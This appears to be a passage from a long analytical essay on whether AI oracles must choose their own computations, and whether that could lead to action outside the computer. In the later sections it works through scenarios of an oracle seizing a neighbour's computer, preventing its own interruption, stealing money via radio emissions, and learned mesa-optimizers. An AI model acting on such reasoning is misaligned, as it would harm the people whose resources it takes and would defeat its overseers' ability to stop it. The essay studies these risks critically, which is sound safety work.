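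Russell developed the method further in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). His program repeatedly takes the computational action with the highest net expected benefit until no action has a positive one, then plays the move that looks best. He tested it at Othello against alpha-beta search, with both programs evaluating positions the same way. Against a depth-six search, it won six games and lost two. It examined 76,371 positions, while its opponent examined 4,640,323, about sixty times as many. Against a depth-two search, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined about a fifth as many positions as its opponent.

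Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, and Russell had adjusted the program's time penalty so that it would play at least as well as its opponent. The difference in positions examined is more impressive, but that count excludes the time the program spent estimating which position to examine next, so the reduction in computing time was presumably smaller.

Russell and Wefald's earlier Othello program used one-step values, although they had shown that the assumption behind them is "untenable in general". It still beat alpha-beta soundly while examining far fewer positions, so a poor estimate of the value of computation can evidently be much better than none.

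Go programs later adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many partly random games that begin with it. UCT, a popular version, chooses the next game to simulate using a rule designed for gamblers facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Hay and colleagues argue that gambling is the wrong model for this choice. A gambler has reason to avoid a bad machine because it loses money, but a simulated game takes the same amount of computation whichever move it begins with, and a move that looks bad may deserve another simulation if it could turn out to be the best. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating, which a program must do at some point to make its move.

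A modified version of Pachi, a strong Go program, chose its simulations at the root of the tree by an upper bound on their value. Deeper in the tree it still used UCT, for lack of a better proposal. It stopped when no simulation seemed worth the time it would take, and saved the unused ones for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the 64% comes from an experiment used to calibrate the stopping threshold, so it may slightly overstate the method's advantage. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. With very few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, saving them helped little.

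### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation. A system could therefore estimate whether that estimate is worth making, then whether the second estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Horvitz wrote in a 1987 footnote that designers would have to impose limits on meta-level effort, found by experiment or by rule of thumb, to avoid an infinite regress.

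Even the first step of the regress may take too much computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing computations is often harder than the problem the computations are meant to solve. Suppose that the oracle with the yes/no question has ten different checks instead of one that it can repeat. The question has only two possible answers, but each check can be in one of three conditions (not yet run, returned yes, or returned no), so a complete plan must cover 3^10, or 59,049, states. With thirty checks, it must cover about 2 × 10^14.

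A system can stop the regress by using a rule that takes little computation at some level, without deliberating about whether to use it. Horvitz and Breese divide a system's total time on a problem into time for solving it, time for planning how to solve it, and time for deciding how much to plan. They treat the last as a small constant, because in their models a short formula gives the best division between planning and solving. If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the system should plan until one more second of planning would save only one second of solving.

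Suppose a job takes 100 seconds without planning and 100/(1 + *t*) seconds after *t* seconds of planning. The best choice is to plan for nine seconds. The job then takes ten more, so the system finishes in 19 seconds instead of 100 and spends nearly half of that time planning. Horvitz reports in his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, that it can be worthwhile to spend part of a system's limited resources on deciding how best to solve a problem. But the formula works only if somebody already knows roughly how much planning helps with problems of this kind. If the system had to work that out each time, the regress would start again.

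Designers can also have a system learn its rule from practice. *Learning to select computations* takes this approach, and some developers now train language models to decide how long to think. The learning takes computation before any question arrives, but that computation can serve all the questions the system later answers. When a question arrives, the system applies the rule without first working out whether doing so is worthwhile. A learned rule may work badly on questions unlike those in training, and the system might have no way to notice without a lot of extra computation.

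Russell and Subramanian propose a more thorough solution, which they call bounded optimality. They argue that Good was optimising the wrong thing. He looked for the best sequence of thoughts for each decision, and no real program can find that sequence without doing further computation that the standard doesn't count. They look instead for the best program that a given machine can run:

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that run on machine *M*

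Here V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in a set of environments **E**. V already accounts for the time the program spends thinking. For example, a chess program that thinks for too long loses on time, which lowers V as any other loss would. The definition therefore needs no separate term for time spent on metareasoning, or on reasoning about metareasoning. If some amount of metareasoning helps, the best program does that amount.

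A best program must exist, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Bounded optimality ends the regress inside the machine by leaving the optimisation to the designers, and its definition leaves out the time they spend thinking.

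They do find the best programs for some very simple machines. One example is an automatic mail sorter, which must read each letter's address and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the sorter has three methods of reading addresses, which take two, five and seven seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after exactly six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second method. The machine doesn't choose between methods while it works, because its designers have already compared them.

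### What a good selector has to estimate

Premise 3 of the argument about oracles is that good selection takes into account how much each computation is expected to contribute to the answer. This is correct as a standard for judging selection, and the theory makes it exact. An optimal policy must choose computations with the highest full value and stop when none has a positive value. In the yes/no example, an oracle that ignored what later checks might contribute would give up a net gain of 0.111.

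Premise 3 is much weaker as a claim about what goes on inside a good selector. The best policy in the same example needs only a counter that goes up by one when a check returns yes and down by one when it returns no. The oracle replies when the count reaches plus three or minus five. This mechanism doesn't represent a probability, a cost or an expected contribution, yet it responds to results as they come in, and no other policy can beat it. Somebody did all the weighing beforehand, when calculating the two thresholds. Russell and Subramanian allow for such cases in general. They treat the utility function as external to the agent, a statement of the designer's problem, and say that an agent's program need not represent it.

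The counter works because the oracle faces only one kind of check, with a known error rate and cost. The ten-check version would need a table with up to 59,049 entries, and an oracle for open scientific questions would need entries for checks that nobody had yet thought of. The three-option example also shows that the right computation to do next can change even when the computations themselves stay the same. For such open-ended questions, a system that estimates values as it works seems far more practical than one that settles every choice in advance. None of these papers proves that it is the only practical kind, and the Go program did well by estimating values at the root of its tree and using a cruder rule everywhere else. So the theory supports premise 3 for hard, unfamiliar questions, but gives it very little support for routine ones.

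The theory also includes almost nothing about the world outside the computer. The states of the meta-level decision process are lists of results, and the only actions are computations and stopping. The outside world enters through two numbers, the score for an answer and the cost of a computation. Horvitz's cost of delay reflects a real patient's suffering, but the program receives it as a curve that a physician has drawn. In the yes/no example, a faster processor might cut the cost of a check from 0.01 to 0.001 and so make longer runs of checks worthwhile. The oracle could follow its best policy without ever trying to get one, because buying a processor is not among its actions.

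## Could an oracle follow a fixed procedure instead of choosing?

An oracle could in principle work on every question by a fixed schedule, an order of computation that its designers set in advance and that no intermediate result can change. It would then have no meta-level agency, because it would never choose what to compute next. According to Premise 2, this cannot work for hard questions. As a claim about logic, the premise is false, because computer scientists know fixed schedules that will eventually answer some very hard questions. The simplest is exhaustive search, which tries every candidate answer in turn and can be very slow, as in the earlier Rubik's Cube example.

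A single pass through a neural network is much faster. A network with a hundred layers puts the question through a hundred rounds of arithmetic and then outputs an answer. It does the same amount of work whether the question asks for the capital of France or a proof that P differs from NP. If a problem needs a million steps that each depend on the one before, a hundred layers won't be enough unless training has found a shortcut. Developers of language models get around this limit by running many passes and feeding the output of each into the next. But then the early passes can change what the later ones work on, so the schedule is no longer fixed.

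### Running every program at once

In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a far more general fixed schedule. His method, universal search, runs every possible program in parallel, checks whatever each one outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the computer's time, so a program of *l* bits gets a fraction 2^(−*l*). Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting guarantee. If some program of *l* bits would find an answer and check it in time *t*, universal search will find an answer within

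2^*l* × *t*

Nobody has to know which program that is, or even that it exists. The factor 2^*l* is the same for questions of any size.

Hutter describes a variant by Li and Vitányi in which program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step of those that remain, and so on, which gives the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The schedule is fixed, so we can work out before the machine starts that the billionth step will go to program 10. The programs' results cannot change this, except that a correct answer ends the run.

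Suppose that the best program for a question is 40 bits long, about the length of five characters of text, and would take one second to run on its own. Universal search may take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 35,000 years, to finish running it. A million processors would reduce that to about thirteen days, but they would still need about 37,000 years for a 60-bit program, and most useful programs are far longer than that.

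Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the factor has to be so enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, so he concludes that they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. The programming language matters a lot, because every wasted bit doubles the time. If a better language shortened the 40-bit program to 20 bits, a single computer would finish in about twelve days. Levin admits that his optimism is "just a feeling" and leaves the size of the factor as an open problem.

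The success of human mathematicians is weak evidence that a fixed schedule would work, because mathematicians don't follow one. They abandon approaches that look hopeless and spend more time on those that look promising. And if useful programs are short in some language, then evolution, training, a designer or something else must have shaped the language to make them short.

Universal search also requires a quick way to check answers, a limitation that better languages wouldn't remove. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's wheat harvest until next year. For such a question, the method would produce endless forecasts and no way to tell which to report.

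A fixed schedule also doesn't rule out agents. Universal search runs every program, including those that choose their own computations, and one of these may be the first to find the answer. A commenter makes a similar point in a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a question-answering AI without agency. The commenter imagines developers who, instead of training a neural network, repeatedly set its internal numbers at random until they find a network that makes few errors. This would involve no clever selection, but the commenter doesn't think people would consider the resulting network any safer.

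### A factor of five

Hutter's own algorithm avoids the factor of 2^*l* on the running time. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the question at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. The algorithm takes at most five times the limit for the best such program, apart from the time needed to calculate that limit and a constant that doesn't depend on the question.

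Hutter illustrates this with matrix multiplication. If there is a method much faster than any now known, and a proof of its speed exists, Hutter's algorithm would already be almost as fast on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

The constant makes this useless in practice. It more than doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^32 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second around three million billion years. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and says the result doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, which would include many questions people might put to an oracle. The algorithm also isn't strictly a fixed schedule, since it switches programs whenever it finds one with a better limit.

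### Letting one result guide the next

An oracle that follows a fixed schedule wastes most of its time on computations that earlier results have made pointless. Suppose an engineer asks an oracle how strong the wind has to be before a proposed bridge sways dangerously. The oracle can simulate the bridge at any wind speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Each simulation takes an hour and shows only whether the bridge sways dangerously. The engineer wants the threshold to within 0.001.

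A fixed schedule would need about 1,000 simulations at evenly spaced speeds, which would take six weeks. If the oracle picks each speed after seeing the last result, it can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining range with each simulation. After ten simulations the range is 1/1,024 wide, and the engineer has an answer the same day.

The difference grows with precision. Finding the threshold to within ε takes about 1/ε simulations with the fixed schedule and about log₂(1/ε) with halving. For a precision of one millionth, the fixed schedule would need about a million simulations and halving about twenty. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a result of this form for active learning, in which a system chooses which examples people label.

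But the fixed schedule can work better if the bridge sways in moderate winds and not in stronger ones, as some structures do. The halving method assumes a single threshold. If the bridge sways only between 0.20 and 0.25, the test at 0.5 shows no swaying, so the oracle searches only stronger winds and never finds the band. The evenly spaced tests would find any such band wider than 0.001.

The engineer may also care more about delay than total computation. With 1,000 computers, the fixed schedule takes one hour and halving takes ten. As a compromise, the oracle could run 31 simulations at once, see which of the 32 gaps contains the threshold, and then run 31 more inside that gap. This takes two hours and 62 simulations, so a single decision halfway through eliminates about 94% of the fixed schedule's simulations. Gwern mentions a similar result for queues, where joining the shorter of two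 randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest delays, and comparing three or more adds relatively little.

Halving doesn't require much agency either. Like the counter that settled the yes/no question, the rule "always test the midpoint" responds to each result without estimating what the next step will contribute. So even where fixed schedules are hopeless, the oracle may not need to be an agent over its computations.

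### Choice at every level

Gwern argues more broadly that agents will beat tools at thinking as well as acting, because a system can improve its answers by making choices at many levels. Within a computation, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on, when to consult a memory, and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from next. It can also request new data where its knowledge is weakest. Another system can choose the network's design, such as the number of layers. At the outermost level, an agent can run experiments in the world.

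Premise 2 is about what an oracle does between receiving a question and answering it, and much of this evidence concerns something else. AlphaGo, the Go program, learned first by predicting human moves, and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern cites this as an advantage of agents. But the self-play was part of training, so it is a reason to let a system explore while it learns, not a reason to think that the finished system has to choose its computations. (AlphaGo did also search through possible moves during its games, which is better evidence for the premise.)

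Even within a computation, some of the things Gwern lists are not choices about what to compute. Attention, which many networks use to concentrate on parts of their input, usually gives every part a weight. The network does the arithmetic even for a part whose weight is so small that it hardly affects the answer. Adaptive computation is a clearer case of choosing, because the network decides after each round whether to do another. Gwern notes that developers have to penalize each round, or the network would spend as long as possible on every problem. This penalty is the cost term in the value of computation.

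He also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can behave exactly like a tool by taking no actions except to communicate its answer, so it does equally well when other actions don't help and can do better when they do. The proof holds for the best possible agent and the best possible tool if, as Gwern requires, the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

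According to Gwern, however, real agents with these extra options are harder to implement, may need much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. He expects their advantage to appear in the long run, as datasets and computers grow. The proof also allows for ties, which we should expect on routine questions with a well-known method, such as adding up a column of figures.

### Choosing before the question arrives

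A fixed procedure can be very good if someone has worked hard enough to find it. Levin recalls a seminar in which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged his colleagues on whether multiplying large numbers must take a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of digits, as it does with the usual method. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and Andrei Toom improved it until the number of steps grew almost in proportion to the number of digits. A computer can follow Karatsuba's method without choosing anything, though Karatsuba presumably tried and dropped other ideas before he found it.

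Here, as with the finished Rubik's Cube program, people did the choosing beforehand, so the objection to oracles doesn't apply to the computer. It is less clear whether the objection applies when a training process finds the procedure. Gradient descent follows a simple rule and doesn't choose between computations, but the network it produces might. If another AI finds the procedure by choosing its own computations, the designers have the same problem with that AI.

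Human designers can choose the computations for narrow domains, as they did for the mail sorter. Gwern acknowledges a contrary view from Eric Drexler, who argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern also quotes Bostrom, who doubts this, arguing that the tasks in a modern economy are so numerous and varied that nobody could write special software for all of them, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready.

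Bostrom's point is strongest against a general oracle, whose users could ask it anything. Even in ordinary software, though, engineers have reasons to stop making these choices by hand. Jeff Dean of Google, whom Gwern also quotes, suggests using machine learning wherever programmers now rely on rules of thumb to decide, for example, which jobs should share a computer. But a system that has learned to schedule jobs still chooses from a short list in a narrow domain, which is far from a general ability to decide what to think about.

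### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Designers can help least when an answer depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes how an AI might handle such cases. He expects a human-level AI to have a model of the world, a planner, and a value function, which is a learned way of scoring the ideas in the model. The value function would score steps of reasoning as well as events. Suppose the AI learns from a conversation that differentiating both sides of an equation sometimes helps. To use this trick, it has to learn when the trick helps, so Byrnes thinks the value function must keep updating while the AI is in use.

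Another of his examples is inventing a better microscope. The planner may find that a smaller laser would make the microscope possible. The AI then needs to mark the smaller laser as valuable too, or it has no reason to work on it. This is a good argument that invention involves choosing ideas by their expected payoff, and no rule like halving seems able to replace that choice.

Byrnes presents his design as an assumption, not as proof that invention has to work this way. He bases it on his view of the human brain and on existing programs such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model. He considers other routes to human-level AI more uncertain but doesn't rule them out.

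Two years earlier, he had been more hopeful about systems without such a design. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he recalls that his first attempt to contribute to the field, a proposal for an oracle unaware of itself, rested partly on the idea that learning purely by prediction might produce a safe AI. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, from the same year, assumes that someone can build safe and capable oracles, and argues that they would be worth having even if agents could do more. If an oracle wasn't powerful enough, it could advise people on how to build a better one themselves. A rogue employee might find it harder to turn an oracle into an autonomous AI than to strip the safeguards from an agent. And outside auditors might be able to verify a rule that advanced AI may only output pixels on a screen, while any limit on how much an agent may affect the world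 would be blurry.

Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His claims about rules and his later account of invention could both be right, because a system could keep to its screen and still choose every idea by its expected payoff. But an auditor who checked the screen would learn nothing about the value function. The later account casts doubt on the assumption that the oracle behind the screen would be safe.

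His plan for improving oracles would also be slow. Gwern points out that if human supervision takes half of a process's time, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. A developer could escape this limit by letting the oracle improve its own methods, and competition would pressure others to do the same.

### Impossible or merely expensive?

Competition could favour meta-level agency even if every developer agreed to build only oracles. A company whose oracle chose its computations well could answer the same questions with less hardware. Its customers would notice lower prices, but they couldn't tell from the answers how the oracle had worked them out.

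In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the commenter who imagined the random networks suspects that more agentic training gives more ability for the same amount of computation. Developers who avoided such training would then need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation might bring back some of the agency they were trying to avoid. The commenter isn't sure which effect would be larger and thinks it might take experiments to find out.

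The "cannot" in premise 2 therefore rests on efficiency and competition, not logic. An oracle that never chose its computations could answer many hard questions, but most of them would take far longer than anyone could wait. Even this weaker claim is unproven. Levin says we have no idea how hard such problems intrinsically are, and he takes Karatsuba's discovery as a warning that common sense is unreliable here. Someone may find a fast fixed procedure for a question that now seems to need years of flexible research.

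In the meantime, a cautious developer could build an oracle that uses only fixed procedures and simple rules, and accept that it will fail at open research problems. This oracle would be much less useful, and its owners would have to resist upgrading it.

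## How could choosing computations lead to action outside the computer?

According to premise 5, a system that chooses its computations well has reason to seek resources, or remove obstacles, outside the computer. The best-known account of how this might happen is in chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Skalse's *Two Senses of “Optimizer”* (2019) quotes in full. Bostrom imagines software searching for a solution to a user's problem. If its methods are sophisticated enough, it may begin by planning which areas to search first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing power. It looks for a plan that meets some internal criterion, such as a good enough chance of finding a solution in time. One such plan might start by getting more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt the search, which would include people.

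The plan scores well because more computers and fewer interruptions make the search more likely to succeed, even though nobody gave this software a goal of gaining power. At first the software makes the best use of the computing power it has, as the librarian did with her afternoon, but by the end it is acquiring more. Its options have grown from ways of searching to anything that would help a search, and the passage includes no explanation for this change.

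### What a cheaper check is worth

The theory of choosing computations explains why the extra resources would be useful. The oracle in the earlier yes/no example runs a second check only if the first returns no. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, its average penalty is 0.0148 per question. Suppose it could also take an action that halves the penalty per check. Its accuracy would stay at 0.648, and its average penalty would fall to 0.0074. The action would therefore be worth taking if its own penalty were less than 0.0074 per question.

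Halving the penalty for each check benefits the oracle much more if it can run as many checks as it likes. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the best policy is to stop once yes results lead by three or no results lead by five. With a penalty of 0.005, the best policy is to wait until yes results lead by five or no results lead by seven. The average number of checks rises from about 12 to about 24, so the total penalty is almost as large as before, but the oracle's accuracy rises from 0.835 to 0.919. The lower penalty is worth about 0.087 per question, nearly twelve times as much as in the two-check case.

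The formula has no term for where a resource comes from. Suppose that the two-check oracle has three ways to halve its costs. It can use an idle processor in its own machine at a cost of 0.001, ask its owner for a faster processor at a cost of 0.006 because of the wait, or take over a computer in the next office at a cost of 0.003. The net gains are 0.0064, 0.0014 and 0.0044, so taking over the neighbour's computer ranks above asking permission. A large enough penalty for using other people's computers would change the ranking, but the designers would have to think of adding it beforehand.

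The benefit of reducing the penalty for a check also grows with the number of questions. Over 1,000 questions, halving that penalty gains the two-check oracle 7.4 in total, enough to justify actions that would be absurd for a single answer. For example, an action with a penalty of 0.5 is worthwhile if the oracle will answer at least 68 questions.

The oracle could also gain by preventing interruptions. Suppose that each check carries a 1% risk that somebody switches the oracle off before it answers, and that giving no answer scores zero. This risk lowers the plan's expected score by about 0.009, so preventing interruptions would help slightly more than halving the penalty for each check. But the oracle could also respond by making fewer checks. If the risk is 5% per check, its best option is to answer at once and accept a score of 0.6. Because that option is always available, an oracle limited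 to two checks can gain at most about 0.033 per question by preventing interruptions. Bostrom's software might likewise find that finishing early is the easiest way to avoid an interruption.

### Four conditions

These sums show that outside resources would help the oracle, but not that the oracle would go after them. For that, four things have to be true:

1. The actions open to the system include some with effects outside the computer.
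2. The system models its own computation as a physical process, which depends on processors, electricity and the people who control them.
3. Its criterion for choosing computations also covers outside actions, and gives them credit for helping the computation along.
4. Its horizon is long enough for the gain to exceed the price.

An ordinary chess engine does not meet these conditions. It chooses which branches of the game tree to search, and it may do so by their expected contribution to its move, as Russell's Othello program did. A faster processor would improve its play, but the engine can only examine positions and play moves. Its model covers the board, not the computer it runs on, its criterion scores positions, and its horizon ends with the game. Its search therefore never includes its power supply. Making the engine a thousand times stronger would not change this, because it would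 only get better at searching the same tree.

In about 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery (recalled in Drexler 2019, *Reframing Superintelligence*). This is true of the goal, but we can't infer from it how an engine that can't represent machinery would behave.

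The condition about modelling is a little too strict, because a system could also learn by trial and error. Skalse mentions a simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Such an agent comes to push its environment in a particular direction without any internal search. If an oracle could send messages over a network, and some messages happened to be followed by faster checks, it might learn to send more of them without having any model of processors. But it would have to try such a message before it could learn from it, so it would be unlikely to arrive at an elaborate plan this way.

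### A player outside the game

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates the difference between the chess engine and Bostrom's software with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. He may experiment to learn which game he is playing, but not to change how he thinks.

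Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and she is made of the same material as the rest of it. She is too small to hold a complete model of that environment. She can reason about and improve herself, but she also has to worry about what might go wrong inside her.

A system that chooses its computations differs from both Alexei and Emmy. Unlike Alexei, it manages its own thinking. But the theory of metareasoning treats thinking as a second game, with a fixed set of moves and a fixed penalty for each. The oracle in the example treats the penalty of 0.01 as one of the rules, whereas Emmy would know that it depends on a processor that somebody could replace. Choosing its computations makes a system an agent with respect to its own thinking, but it does not make the system like Emmy, as premise 5 requires.

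Nobody has a complete theory of how an agent like Emmy should choose. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple program that can take either five dollars or ten and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Given enough time, such a program can prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and it takes the five because of that proof. The proof is valid because the program does in fact take the five, which makes "I take the ten" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

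This is a reason to be wary of confident claims about what a self-modelling oracle would do. It is not much comfort, because people are also in Emmy's position and still manage to take the ten.

An oracle's users might unintentionally push it towards modelling itself. As *Tools versus agents* points out, a planner that draws on all the resources its users have would count the AI itself among them. If a hospital asks its oracle how to shorten waiting times with everything the hospital owns, a thorough answer has to consider the oracle. This knowledge belongs to the object level, and it meets the condition only if it also reaches the part of the system that decides what to compute. Drexler uses translation software to show that a system can have knowledge without using it in this way. A good translator needs to know about sport, technology and human motives, but it only turns one piece of text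 into another.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

Skalse argues that Bostrom's passage shifts between two meanings of "optimizer". The word can mean something that solves a computational problem, such as a program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule, or something that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. Bostrom begins with software that is very good at organising its own computation and ends with software that acquires hardware and removes people. Skalse calls this jump unexplained and has seen no good argument that a problem-solver would become the second kind of optimizer merely by becoming more powerful.

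He asks us to compare two computers. One solves very large linear programs, a standard type of planning problem, very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may well be the better solver, so the difference between them isn't how powerful they are.

One commenter on Skalse's post argued that the distinction fails for real solvers, because they work by rearranging matter inside a computer and so already act on their environment. Only the skill of the engineers confines a solver's effects to the machine, and every optimizer of the first sort is therefore also one of the second, according to this commenter. Another commenter replied that changing the environment isn't enough to make something an optimizer of the second sort, since a running computer warms the room but doesn't adjust its work to keep the room warm.

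That answer is right. Warming a room takes no plan, and premise 5 is about systems that select outside effects because they help.

Another comment on the post comes closer to supporting Bostrom's argument. Suppose an optimizer looks for the program that will answer a question soonest, predicts how long each candidate would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. One candidate might drive currents through the computer so that it emits radio waves, reach a nearby wireless router, steal money online, and have extra hardware delivered and plugged in. If the optimizer predicted that this program would finish first, it would run it. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows how choosing computations could lead to action outside the computer. The candidates must include programs with outside effects, and the optimizer must predict those effects and score programs by real elapsed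 time. The commenter adds that scoring programs by a fixed formula for running time would prevent this particular problem.

Skalse is right that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from the power of the search. But Bostrom wrote only that such a plan "might" turn up, and the radio example shows that it could if the four conditions held. How often they would hold is still in dispute.

### Bounded tasks and fixed resources

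Drexler thinks that most useful work would not lead an AI system to act outside the computer. He accepts that a wide range of goals would give an agent reason to gather resources and preserve itself, but only if those goals have indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and applying more intelligence to the sentence would not widen that goal. He argues that a long-term pursuit of resources would bring no net benefit for a task like this.

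He also argues that optimization, a common source of worry, can make a system less dangerous. Optimizing a machine for one job removes what it would need for others, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers optimize an AI system for a bounded task and penalize it for the resources it uses, they should expect it to lose abilities that don't help with the task. Planning to acquire hardware takes computation, so strong optimization would tend to remove that planning as well.

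The running example partly supports him. Suppose that working out how to get a faster processor takes as much computation as five checks, or 0.05. The two-check oracle would gain only 0.0074 on a single question, so it should consider the idea only if it expects at least seven questions. But the oracle with unlimited checks gains 0.087 on its first question, which is more than the planning takes. Minsky's remark also concerned a short horizon, a single game of chess. A short horizon therefore protects us only when more computing power would add little to the answer.

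For hard questions, Drexler's case depends more on fixed resources. He describes the task of designing an AI system "using given machine resources within an acceptably short time", which he says involves no open-ended activity in the world. If the task is to do as well as possible with this computer in an hour, getting a second computer doesn't help to achieve it. The argument works if the system's criterion for selecting computations includes the limit, but not if the limit appears only in the developers' description of the task and the system favours whatever improves the answer.

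Penalizing computation time discourages idle planning, as Drexler says, but it also gives the two-check oracle something to gain from faster computation. Without the penalty, halving the time each check takes would not improve the oracle's score. Designers could avoid this by penalizing steps instead of seconds, since a faster processor takes the same number of steps.

Drexler concedes that people will want AI systems that sound dangerous when described. An engineering assistant, for example, should be able to model the world, make plans and discuss them. He would build it from separate components, with one to talk with users, one to turn their wishes into specifications, and others to generate and test designs. None of them has the task of improving itself or the world. This is a plausible way to build an oracle for engineering, where people already divide the work like this, but less plausible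 for open research problems, where nobody knows beforehand what the components should be.

Even then, a system could gain resources without planning to. Drexler notes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing valuable services. A company whose oracle gives good answers will probably buy it more processors. He compares the overall drift towards more resources to the behaviour of an economy and warns against treating it as the will of an agent.

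### Learning to meet the conditions

Developers keep changing an AI system while they train it, unlike Skalse's two computers, which stay fixed. A commenter on his post agreed that a problem-solver won't generally rewrite itself into something that steers the world, but pointed out that gradient descent could make that change. The commenter thought it very likely that training would often produce a problem-solver first and an agent later. Bostrom's passage doesn't mention this cause, though the commenter gave no example of it happening.

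Some of the four conditions are easy to meet in this way. Developers give a system outside actions when they let it run code or use the internet. A system trained on a large body of text will learn about processors, electricity and the companies that own them. Its horizon may lengthen if developers reward it for the results of long projects instead of single answers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts that AI systems will get better at taking initiative as developers train them on harder and harder problems.

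The criterion is harder to predict. Training can directly reinforce an outside action only if the system tries it during training and scores better as a result. A system that can only read and answer during training can't succeed in getting hardware, so training won't reinforce its attempts. To seek hardware anyway, the system would have to apply a habit it learned inside the computer to the outside world, as Langosco suspects a predictor would.

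Another commenter on Skalse's post describes how this might happen. A system learns to fill in hidden parts of a fixed dataset, which involves no contact with the world. With enough knowledge, it works out that it is an AI, guesses at its surroundings, and considers that its own operations might affect its data by an unintended route, such as radio signals. If it predicts using certain plausible rules of thumb, it could end up choosing predictions for their effects on itself. The commenter was "not super-confident about any of this". Each step is possible, but the commenter gives no reason to think that all of them are likely together.

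### When the chosen computation is itself an optimizer

The danger can also come from the computation an oracle chooses, since an oracle that meets none of the four conditions could still choose a computation that meets them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raise the possibility that agents simulated inside an oracle might bargain with it or distort its answers. For example, suppose a government asks an oracle how a foreign minister would respond to an offer, and the oracle's most accurate method is to simulate the minister in detail. The simulated minister might work out that she is in a simulation and that her response will shape a real negotiation. She could then feign outrage to get her country a better offer, and the oracle's answer would serve her plan even though it reported her reaction faithfully.

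This requires a very detailed simulation, and a simulated person who has some way to discover her situation. Most forecasts of what people will do don't need such a simulation. For example, a pollster can predict an election without simulating voters' thoughts.

An oracle that writes programs raises a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* observes that a search often finds something that can itself search for a solution, rather than the solution itself. It gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and delegates making money to a subordinate agent that wants only money. The subordinate may propose plans that look profitable and harmless but would destroy the world to make more money. Any search over a space rich enough to contain agents can produce such a subordinate by accident. Universal search, which runs every possible program, is an extreme case.

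An oracle that writes a program to sort a list runs little risk of this, because short, well-understood programs can sort lists. The risk grows when the oracle needs a program for a problem it can't solve itself. It then has to judge the program mainly by its results, so an agent with other aims could pass by producing good results.

Training can also make the oracle itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks of the time were like the bottle cap. But gradient descent, which is itself an optimizer, might select a network that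 runs its own search because that network performs best on the task. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the term refers to the whole network rather than a smaller agent inside it.

They expect this to happen more often when a system has to deal with many different kinds of task, and they support the idea with a simple model. Optimization is measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies *P* bits in total. It can use them to tune the network's behaviour, but it must then divide them among *N* kinds of task. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on giving the network a search worth *x* bits, which the network can apply in full to whichever task it faces. Each task then benefits from

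(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and training picks the *x* that makes this largest. The table works this out for *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², a cost chosen only for illustration.

| Kinds of task (*N*) | Bits per task without inner search | Best inner search (*x*) | Bits per task with it |
|---|---|---|---|
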